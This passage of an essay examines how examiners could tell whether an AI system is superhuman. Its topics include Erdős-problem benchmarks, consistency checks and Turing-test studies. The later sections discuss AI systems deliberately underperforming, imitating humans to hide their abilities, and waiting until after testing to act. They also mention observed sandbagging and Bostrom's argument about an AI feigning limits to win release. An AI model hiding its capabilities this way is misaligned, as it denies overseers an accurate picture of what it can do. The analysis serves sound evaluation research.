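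A committee reveals which breakthrough it has chosen only after the developers have fixed the system's design and training method. The committee then trains the system on data from before the breakthrough and gives it the questions that puzzled scientists at the time, without hinting that an answer exists. The system can request experiments, and a separate team supplies the results of those that people of the period could have run. The team can refuse experiments that would have cost far more than the ones behind the original discovery. The test ends when the system offers a theory or gives up.

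The main difficulty is keeping the answer from leaking into the test. Today's language models were trained on texts about relativity, so the committee needs a new one trained only on old material. If the committee collects 100 million documents and misdates one in 10,000, 10,000 later documents could get in, such as an 1890 textbook reprinted with a modern introduction. The people who choose the data and word the questions also know the answer. Asking about the behaviour of light, out of all the puzzles physicists had in 1905, is already something of a hint. Benrimoh and colleagues would have historians of science reconstruct the original questions, which should help, but nobody could prove that the questions were free of hints.

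The cut-off date matters too. Hendrik Lorentz published the central equations of special relativity in 1904, without Einstein's interpretation of them. A system with data up to early 1905 would therefore start much closer to the theory than one with data up to 1890.

A system that passed would have matched one of the best human achievements, but after reading far more than any physicist could, and this wouldn't put it above the best humans. Benrimoh and colleagues describe the test as one of "candidacy" for superintelligence. They would therefore like systems that pass to go on to problems nobody has solved yet. They also accept that a system might fail because there is too little text from before 1905, and still make discoveries with today's data.

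### Sixty-eight open problems

Unsolved problems remove most of the risk of leakage, because nobody has published a solution. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of them, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website. In August 2026, 652 were still open. For a benchmark run by Epoch AI, Bloom chose 68 that seemed especially difficult and interesting.

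Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* gives a system one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. The system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A computer can then check every step without the examiner having to understand the argument, though she must still make sure that the Lean version of the question means the same as the original.

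Of the first five models tested, only GPT-6 Astra solved any problems, and it solved two. Epoch AI then ran further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, which raised the total to five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

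Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Two examples are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7, the second of which has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of $n$ numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of $2^n$ as one likes. This is a strong lower bound on Astra's ability in one area of mathematics, because the problem was famous and many people had worked on it.

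The failures don't provide a comparable upper bound. A system that solves a problem in one attempt out of three on average will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. A system might also find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites another Erdős problem, on unit distances, for which an AI-written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines derived an earlier result that the paper could cite.

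Further results soon confirmed that the low score was not a limit on AI in general. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs from OpenAI.

However, humans score zero on this benchmark by construction, because Bloom would have left out any problem that someone had already solved, so 17 to 0 is not a fair comparison between these systems and mathematicians. For example, if two equally able solvers can each solve a random half of 100 problems, and we remove the 50 that the first one solves, the second will solve about 25 of the rest and the first will solve none.

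The First Proof project has the opposite bias. Its problems come from mathematicians who have already solved them but not published the answers, so humans score 100%. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, four AI systems took part in the second round, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. A fair comparison would use problems that neither humans nor AI systems had tried, and give both the same time and resources.

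### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, in the release that solved so many of Bloom's problems, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in theoretical computer science.

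Errors were found within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts made the discovery that led to the withdrawals.

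Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read them all in a day. Infobae reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. For these, the remaining doubt is mostly whether the Lean statements match the manuscripts' claims. The rest need human readers to check them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results.

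Reading is slow, which matters a great deal when the examiner is weaker than the solver. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described a colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes an estimate that, in an earlier round of First Proof, the systems together solved perhaps eight problems but also produced thousands of pages of garbage. In some cases, a crucial mistake was hidden deep inside a tedious calculation. For the second round, the organisers needed thirty referees to grade 39 submissions.

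### Selection, search and human help

A correct proof of an open problem is good evidence that someone or something found it, but a system could produce such a proof in several ways without being better than mathematicians.

The simplest problem with these tests is selective reporting. If 1,000 people each give a system a different problem that it has a 0.5% chance of solving, it will solve about five. If only those five results are announced, the system will look much more capable than it is. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, and they address it in their benchmark by fixing the list of problems in advance.

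For its October release, OpenAI did give a denominator of about 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't quite a success rate, because one family can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it considered significant. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the failures were much harder than the successes.

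A problem can also be open without being hard. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports his warning that nobody had seriously tried many of the easier Erdős problems, so an AI that solves one after 50 years hasn't beaten 50 years of human effort. Other supposedly open problems had already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Bloom corrected him. The model had done a useful literature search, finding published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Both explanations are much less likely for the 68 problems because of how they were selected.

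A system that can check its own proofs could also find one by trying until one passes. It would still have to know roughly where to look, because there are about $10^{340}$ strings of 200 characters from an alphabet of 50, far too many to search blindly. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that applied a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully used on the problem before. Within days, people solved other important problems with related techniques, which suggests that the solution wasn't just luck.

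But the amount of guided search still affects the comparison with people. Epoch AI's five solutions took more than $220,000 of computing, or about $44,000 each. Nobody has offered mathematicians the same money to work on the same 68 problems.

Human help is the hardest explanation to rule out from the answers alone. OpenAI says almost all of its October results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). However, it didn't publish the prompts, and a single prompt can contain the key idea. Some mathematicians suspect the model generated some of the questions itself, because they are very specific or go against what experts believed. That would mean less human help, but it would also make selection a possible explanation again, since the model could have chosen questions it was able to answer.

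A similar dispute concerns the model's claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Infobae reports that two mathematicians who had been working on it accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

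A laboratory can test whether the enzymes work as described, but that won't settle who deserves the credit. An examiner would need a record of everything Claude received, and would then have to estimate the chance that a good biologist with the same information would have reached the same conclusion. If that chance is 80%, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.25, even for a system that was certain to reach the conclusion. If the Copenhagen findings played no part, the ratio could be much higher.

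### Letting the machine set the exam

Examiners could ask the machine to write harder questions instead of looking for them themselves. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI* proposes "AI's First Exam", in which the system writes a test for humans. Experts must be unable to answer the questions even with search engines, spreadsheets and other AI models, but the answers must be easy for people to understand and verify once the system reveals them. The essay claims that any system that can do this is obviously a superintelligence.

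Hard questions are easy to set by starting from the answer. Anyone can multiply 2,003 by 3,001 to get 6,011,003 and then ask for the two factors. If the factors were primes of about 300 digits each, a laptop could still produce the question, and checking the answer would take one multiplication, but no known method could find the factors in a reasonable time. The author therefore added a rule that the system must be able to solve its own test without the answer key.

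In a trial with the original rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose an easy approach. It wrote a 20-word sentence for people to reconstruct from the words' first letters, their total Scrabble value and another numerical total. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a list of ten words that supposedly obeyed a hidden rule. When it wrote out the answer key, it found that the first word broke the rule.

By autumn 2026, Astra could have set a much better exam, made up of the five Erdős problems that it had solved and humans had not. It had no answer key to start from, and Lean could confirm the answers, though people might not find all of them easy to understand. But 56 of the other 63 problems remained unsolved after two to five attempts each. Such an exam would be good evidence of exceptional ability in parts of mathematics. It wouldn't show superintelligence, because a system that sets its own exam can avoid everything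 it is bad at.

### Answers that contradict each other

Outside mathematics, an examiner often has no proof to check but can still catch some mistakes by comparing answers. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't, the two add up to 1.2 instead of 1. The examiner can tell that at least one of these forecasts is off by 0.1 or more without knowing the right probability.

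Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method. They find groups of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then search for cases where the model's answers break that relation. For example, a model's forecast of the men's 100-metre world record for a later year shouldn't be slower than its forecast for an earlier one.

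They tried the method on chess engines, because grandmasters can't reliably grade moves that are better than their own. If a position has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change it either. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), the engine Leela's evaluation shifted by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 rotated or reflected positions. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then lowered the chance to 0% after that move was played. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced such failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

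An inconsistency shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not that the system is below human level, since Leela was superhuman when it made these mistakes.

GPT-4 was much less consistent as a forecaster than Leela was at chess. On a scale from 0 to 1, Fluri and colleagues counted any inconsistency above 0.2 as strong. GPT-4 was strongly inconsistent on 11% of pairs of opposite questions and 59% of tests of Bayes' rule. A prompt that told it to consider the opposite question as well reduced the first figure to 3%, but it didn't make the model more consistent overall, because the second figure rose to 69%.

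A forecaster can also be perfectly consistent and useless. Someone could write a novel about the next ten years and give a probability of 1 to everything that happens in it and 0 to everything that doesn't. If the plot doesn't contradict itself, these forecasts will pass every consistency check, however absurd it is.

In practice, consistency may still be a useful clue. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by how much money a bettor could make from it. Imagine that the forecaster in the first example buys bets at its own prices. It pays 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. The seller collects $1.20, pays out exactly $1 and makes 20 cents whatever happens. The researchers' actual measure uses a market in which prices move as people trade. For an event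 and its opposite, with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

With 0.7 and 0.5 this comes to about 0.04, four times the level at which they count a check as failed.

Paleka and colleagues then compared language models' consistency with their accuracy on questions whose outcomes were already known. The more consistent models usually forecast better, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks. But when the researchers adjusted forecasts to remove contradictions, accuracy didn't improve, so consistency seems to have reflected skill in these models rather than caused it. Consistency might stop indicating skill if developers trained directly for it, and nobody knows whether the correlation continues above the level of the best human forecasters.

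### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert knows the answer, but several can each rule out some possible answers. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a way to estimate a system's accuracy from such judgements.

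Each question has $K$ possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist. The examiner picks one of the answers at random and asks the specialist responsible for it whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the examiner has one wrong answer and checks whether the system chose it. A system that is right never does. A system that is wrong has chosen one of the $K-1$ wrong answers, and the rejected answer is equally likely to be any of them, so the two match once in $K-1$ times. If $q$ is how often the system picks the rejected answer, then $q = (1 - \text{accuracy})/(K-1)$, or

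$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (K-1)q.$$

With four possible answers and 1,000 rejections, a system that picks the rejected answer 80 times has a $q$ of 0.08 and an estimated accuracy of $1 - 3 \times 0.08 = 76\%$. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If the examiner knew the correct answers to 1,000 questions, the margin would be under 3 points, so she needs about 3.6 times as many rejections as known answers for the same precision.

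The choice must be random because specialists who could pick the answers they found easiest to reject would mostly name implausible ones that the system would never choose. In the extreme case $q$ would be 0, and the formula would give an accuracy of 100% to a system that often chose plausible wrong answers.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on questions with known answers, and created the rejections from the answer key instead of asking specialists. With 300 rejections, they estimated GPT-5-nano's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions at 92.7%, the same as with the full key. The method worked much worse on a small set of company reports from 16 industries. The estimate there was 11%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, while ordinary marking gave 19%.

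This method could show that a system is better than any one specialist, but probably not that it is better than all of them together. If every specialist can reliably accept or reject one answer, then asking all $K$ of them reveals the correct one. The examiner's team could therefore have answered every question on the test, and the method only saves the team the work of doing so. On questions the whole team could not answer, the specialists' rejections might be wrong too.

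### Scoring by results

Forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known. The usual *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its continuing contest between people and language models. After adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Lower scores are better, so the best humans were ahead at the time, but much stronger models have appeared since.

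Even a superhuman forecaster may find it hard to clearly outscore humans. If an event has a 70% chance given everything anyone could know, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and gets an average Brier score of 0.21. A human who says 0.65 averages 0.2125. An examiner would need about 1,300 such questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error. The unpredictability of events causes this ceiling effect, and harder questions of the same kind don't remove it. Long-range questions might give a superior forecaster more of an advantage, but the examiner would have to wait years for the results.

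Persuasion tests give faster results. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, report that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The examiner can count donations without judging which arguments were better, just as she can see who won a chess game without judging the moves. This is direct evidence of superhuman performance at raising donations, relative to those canvassers and under the experiment's conditions.

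When a judge can't check a plan or a theory, she may have to go by how convincing the explanation is. If the system is better than debate champions at convincing people, it could convince her of a bad theory as well as a good one, so her being convinced is much weaker evidence that the theory is right.

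## Whether a superhuman system could pass for a human

A system that can persuade strangers or prove theorems might hide these abilities and try to look ordinary. Turing considered this when he proposed his test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Some people thought that an interrogator could expose any machine by setting it sums, because its "deadly accuracy" would give it away. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes, chosen to confuse the interrogator.

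### A forgotten carry

In a sample conversation from the same paper, the interrogator asks the hidden player to add 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds the player answers 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but it is a very human one, because forgetting to carry the one into the hundreds column gives exactly this answer. An answer of 618,003 would be much more suspicious. Turing expected that an unsuitable kind of mistake would probably reveal a faulty machine.

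Turing also noticed that the imitation works in only one direction. A man who pretended to be the machine would fail at once, because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, uses this asymmetry to define relative intelligence. Someone of type B talks to a partner who is equally likely to be another B or an A pretending to be a B. If B guesses which it is with probability at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$, for some small $\epsilon$, then A is at least as intelligent as B. If Bs can't fool As in the same way, A is strictly more intelligent. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) lets the imitator first question a copy of its target for as long as it likes.

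A successful imitation therefore shows only that a system is at least as able as the person it imitated, in the abilities the imitation required. A machine that passes for a school-leaver has shown that it can talk like one, but it might be able to do far more.

### What an imitator has to know

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, call an AI "artificially stupid" at a task if its designers have deliberately limited it to match human ability. They propose such limits to make AI safer, but argue that working out the limits is very hard. A complete description of human limits would cover which questions a person can answer in a given time and which wrong answers people tend to give. Anyone with that description could use it to pass a Turing test on any subject, so writing it must be at least as hard as passing the test. Passing the test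 is in turn as hard as any problem that people can solve, because an interrogator can pose any such problem as a question.

The argument seems right about complete imitation, but it doesn't rule out a superintelligence passing for a human. It implies that a perfect imitator needs roughly human ability in every field, which a superintelligence would have. A system that is superhuman in only one domain might lack that range. Stockfish can beat any human at chess, but its search for the best move doesn't indicate which bad moves people find tempting.

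Partial imitation can be very easy. Trazzi and Yampolskiy describe Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English and convinced 33% of its judges that it was human. The judges forgave its bad grammar and ignorance because both suited the character. A.L.I.C.E., which won an annual Turing-test contest three times, mostly chose from a long list of canned answers. Neither program had much ability to hide, so their success shows that imitating a human in a short conversation may take little skill.

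### Chatting with two strangers

Much better programs have taken the Turing test since 2025. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Across 1,023 games, the median conversation had eight messages.

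Some models received only a short prompt that told them to convince the interrogator they were human and gave some background about the game. Others also received the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. They later repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and 205 new participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The win rate is how often the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

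| Machine | Prompt | Length of game | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
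| ELIZA | None | 15 minutes | 17% |

GPT-4o is vastly more capable than ELIZA but was no better at passing for human. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and mostly made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings. When they judged a witness human because it didn't know something, they were unusually likely to be right, so a machine that answered everything would have been recognised as a machine. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models succeeded by making humanlike mistakes rather than by displaying knowledge.

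He adds that the models could appear human but were perhaps less good at working out how, since they needed researchers to write the persona. A Finnish experiment weakens that conclusion. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players got and had it write its own prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. They expected ChatGPT to fail, because models have less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language.

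The 36 games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on language. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and the model wrote it fluently. Judges did better when they asked about known weaknesses of language models, but they tried this in only 24 of 178 rounds.

Segersven and Henttonen counted the test as passed if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which makes passing easier in a small study. They measured accuracy as correct verdicts minus incorrect ones, divided by the total, and got 0.03. With only 36 games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right more than twice as often as they were wrong. The result is evidence against easy detection, but it can't show that the model was indistinguishable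 from a Finn.

In some recent tests, people could usually tell the machine from a human. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot set no time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), and only one participant mistook the model for a human. Extra time may have helped, but tripling the time didn't help the interrogators in San Diego, and the Finnish games were long too. The model in *A Rigorous Turing Test* was also older than GPT-4.5. When people judged recorded speech in *Human or Machine?* (2026), they were right 73% of the time. The best of nine AI judges was right only 63% of the time, so an examiner can't simply replace human judges with AI.

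The judges in San Diego were untrained and had no prize for being right. The most accurate ones typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried this. Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts, paying for accuracy and letting interrogators practise with feedback. The results show that these models can pass for human with untrained judges, but until someone runs such tests, we won't know whether they can also fool experts.

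### Too human

Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong about a machine imitating a human as often as they are about a man pretending to be a woman. He also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was separate from his question, though people often treat it as the pass mark.

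In the three-player version, a perfect imitator should win half its games. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine should never do better than that, and GPT-4.5's 73% win rate shows why. An interrogator who knew about this result could reverse her first impression in every game and be right 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 fooled interrogators because it behaved differently from the human players, in a way that better fitted the interrogators' idea of a human.

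Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so two people might not split the games evenly either. This is a fair defence of calling the result a pass. For detection, though, it matters more that the conversations contained a usable difference, which the interrogators interpreted backwards.

### Engines that play like people

Chess offers a much more precise measure of imitation. The Maia programs are neural networks that predict which move a human of a given rating will play. The first version used a separate network for each band of ratings, and Maia-2 combined them. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduce Maia-3 in *Chessformer*. It also uses the previous positions in the game, since people follow plans and repeat their habits. They tested the programs on 884,049 positions from human blitz games on Lichess, excluding opening moves and moves made in severe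 time trouble. Maia-3 predicted the human's move 57.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for Allie, the previous leader, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia.

This doesn't mean that Maia-3 gives itself away in the other 43% of positions. Human players often disagree, so not even a perfect model of them could predict every move. In a position where 60% of players of some rating take a pawn and 40% castle, the best prediction is always to take the pawn, and it is right 60% of the time. But a program that always took the pawn would be easy to expose over many games, because people would sometimes castle. A perfect imitator would take the pawn 60% of the time and castle 40% of the time, so it would match a random player's choice with probability

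$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52.$$

A system that imitates better therefore predicts less accurately. Turing made the same point about a digital computer imitating a machine that measures π slightly inaccurately. The computer should choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, instead of always giving the best value.

Monroe and colleagues calculated the match rate from recorded games, so it doesn't show how often an opponent would take Maia-3 for a person. Predicted moves can also differ from human ones in ways the rate doesn't capture. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared an earlier Maia's move preferences with Leela's. Maia had most of the human biases the study looked for, such as a bias toward captures and checks. But people also tend to overlook backward moves, and Maia showed no more bias against those than Leela did.

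An imitator has a harder task if the judge knows the person it claims to be. Researchers can identify individual chess players from a few games. According to *Matilda* (2026), adapting Maia to one player raised its match rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 of that player's games. A later program, Maia4All, can make individual predictions from about 20 games. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) found that adapting Maia-2 brought an improvement of just 0.5%, and describes move accuracy as a poor measure of a player's style.

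The network design behind Maia-3, which imitates human chess players, also made the already superhuman chess engine Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. The same kind of network can learn to play like a club player or to beat the engine Stockfish, depending on what its developers train it to do. Somebody who sees only club-level moves therefore can't tell whether the developers could have produced a superhuman player instead.

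### What imitation costs the imitator

An imitator has to give up nearly all of its advantage for as long as it behaves like a human. To see why, imagine listing every possible course of behaviour in some period, including every answer, pause and action. A human follows course $x$ with probability $Q(x)$, and the system follows it with probability $P(x)$. The *total variation distance* between them is

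$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

It is 0 if the two behave identically and 1 if they never do the same thing. Now let $f(x)$ be any score between 0 and 1 for a course of behaviour, such as the share of problems solved. The system's average score exceeds the human's by

$$\sum_x f(x)\,[P(x) - Q(x)] \;\le \sum_{x:\,P(x) > Q(x)} [P(x) - Q(x)] = \delta.$$

The inequality holds because dropping the negative terms can only raise the sum and no score is above 1. The last step holds because each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so the total amount by which the system's probabilities exceed the human's equals the total amount by which they fall short elsewhere. Each total is therefore half the sum of absolute differences. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the same bound in the other direction.

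The table applies this to a researcher's year of work, with invented probabilities.

| Year's work | Score | Human | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.2 | 50% | 45% |
| Good | 0.6 | 45% | 45% |
| Outstanding | 1.0 | 5% | 10% |

The distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.05 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.05$. The human averages 0.42 and the system 0.46, so the system's lead is 0.04, within the limit of 0.05. If $\delta$ were 0, the averages would have to be equal, so a perfect imitator gains no measurable advantage while it imitates, even if it could have done better.

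Informally, if a score differed greatly between the human and the system, the observer could use it to tell them apart. Mitropolsky draws a similar lesson from cryptography. Numbers are *pseudorandom* if no observer with limited computing power can distinguish them from random ones. Such numbers work as well as random ones in any task within the same limits. Likewise, if no test people can actually run separates the system from a human, then no score people can actually calculate will show a large average difference between them.

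The limit on what a system can do while passing for a human depends on whom it imitates. A system passing for a great physicist could still make a great physicist's discoveries. If it ran 1,000 copies of itself, each behaving exactly like a physicist, every copy would pass when tested separately, but together they could do the work of a large research institute. To apply the limit to the whole group, an observer would have to compare the copies' combined output with one physicist's.

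### Small differences add up

In practice, imitators will be imperfect, and longer observation makes their imperfections easier to find. Suppose people get 10% of a certain kind of sum wrong, while a machine deliberately gets only 5% wrong. For one sum, the distance $\delta$ is 0.05. If the player is equally likely to be either, the best possible judge is right with probability $(1+\delta)/2$, or 52.5%. The table shows how this changes as she sees more sums, assuming that each is independent of the rest.

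| Sums | Total variation distance | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| 100 | 0.67 | 83% |
| 400 | 0.94 | 97% |

After 100 sums, the best rule is to guess "machine" if there were seven or fewer mistakes. The machine makes that few 87% of the time, and a human 21% of the time.

The pattern of the machine's mistakes could also reveal it. If it made the right number of arithmetic errors but scattered them at random, too few would be forgotten carries, and its error rate would not rise as a tiring person's would. A judge could check many such features, and the machine would have to match them all to pass as human.

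A small advantage can still add up to a large total gain before anyone notices it. If a good human succeeds at half of a set of tasks, a system with a 55% success rate gets about 20 extra successes in 400 tasks, which is two standard deviations above the human average. A system with a 50.5% success rate needs 40,000 tasks to reach two standard deviations, and by then it has about 200 extra successes. The bound still holds, because the average gain per task is only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. An examiner who cares about the total gain therefore has to track results over a very large number of tasks.

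### What the bound leaves out

The calculation for the sums assumed that the judge knows people get 10% of them wrong, but few judges would know this. If she thinks that 5% is normal, she will take the machine for a typical person and real people for careless ones. This is roughly what happened in San Diego and Finland, where the judges' mistakes came largely from false beliefs about how people write. The total variation distance describes the real difference between a system and humans, but an observer can't measure it without knowing the human baseline. Even in chess, which has an excellent baseline, an engine that helps with only two moves a game usually can't be detected from the moves.

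A distance of 0.01 limits the average advantage to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that is up to £100 million if the best outcome is worth £10 billion more than the worst. A distance that small also allows the system to do something 1% of the time that a human would never do. The examiner would probably have to watch about 100 such periods before she saw it once, and the first time might be decisive.

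A system could also wait until after the test to do anything superhuman. If it completes 10,000 tasks without a superhuman act, the examiner can be 95% confident that the chance of one is below about 3 in 10,000 per task. This assumes that the chance stays the same, which it won't if the system is waiting for something that never occurs in a test. Burden argues that evaluation is fundamentally about predicting how a system will perform once people are using it, and in this case the test results wouldn't predict that.

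A record of a system's past behaviour may reveal little about what it will do in new cases. In 1950 Turing illustrated this with a small program he had written for the computer in Manchester, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried.

### Why watching cannot set an upper limit

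A superhuman system that imitated a human perfectly would be just as likely as a human-level system to produce a record of human-level work. The likelihood ratio between the two therefore stays at 1 however long an observer watches, and she cannot conclude from such a record that the system can do no better.

A worked example shows what she can learn. Say that 10 of every 100 systems are superhuman, and that 2 of those 10 would imitate a human perfectly. The remaining 90 really are at human level. A long record of human-level work rules out the 8 superhuman systems that would have tried their best, and leaves 92 candidates. The probability that this one is superhuman therefore falls from 10% to

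$$\frac{2}{92} \approx 2.2\%,$$

but no further observation of the same kind can lower it. How low it goes depends on how common the observer thinks perfect imitators are, and she can't get that figure from this record.

Researchers have observed AI models deliberately underperforming. Trazzi and Yampolskiy repeat Bostrom's more worrying version of the argument, though they don't report seeing it happen. An AI that wanted to be released would behave well under observation whether it was friendly or malicious, and one that understood it was being watched might limit the intelligence it showed. A superintelligence that imitated people perfectly would also need a much better model of human behaviour than anyone has shown a machine to have, so the 2 in 100 figure above may be far too high or far too low.

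### Three attempts to get round this

An examiner could reward the system for full effort. If its score rises, she learns that the earlier score wasn't its limit, but the new score is only another lower bound. If the score doesn't change, the system may have reached its limit, or it may not want the reward. She has to know what it values, as with the chess player who took a bribe to lose. A £1,000 prize for winning won't persuade someone who expects to make £5,000 from being underestimated. The reward also can't work if the system expects her to restrict it once it reveals what it can do.

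Watching for longer is more useful against imperfect imitators, for the reasons in the table of sums. Longer observation also means that a system must give up superhuman results for longer to pass as human, and one with urgent goals may not wait. But some systems lose very little by waiting, and no length of observation can expose a perfect imitator.

The most promising evidence comes from inside the system, although using that evidence means no longer judging from outputs alone. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend that designers show supervisors which processes run, when they run and how much computing each task takes, and that they prevent the AI from erasing these records. If a program correctly calculated a sum as 105,721 but printed 105,621, a record of its calculations might contain the correct total, which would be strong evidence that it can add better than its answers suggest.

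Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence, because a supervisor may not recognise a superhuman line of thought when she sees it. A system might also avoid doing a calculation at all while someone is watching, leaving no trace to find.

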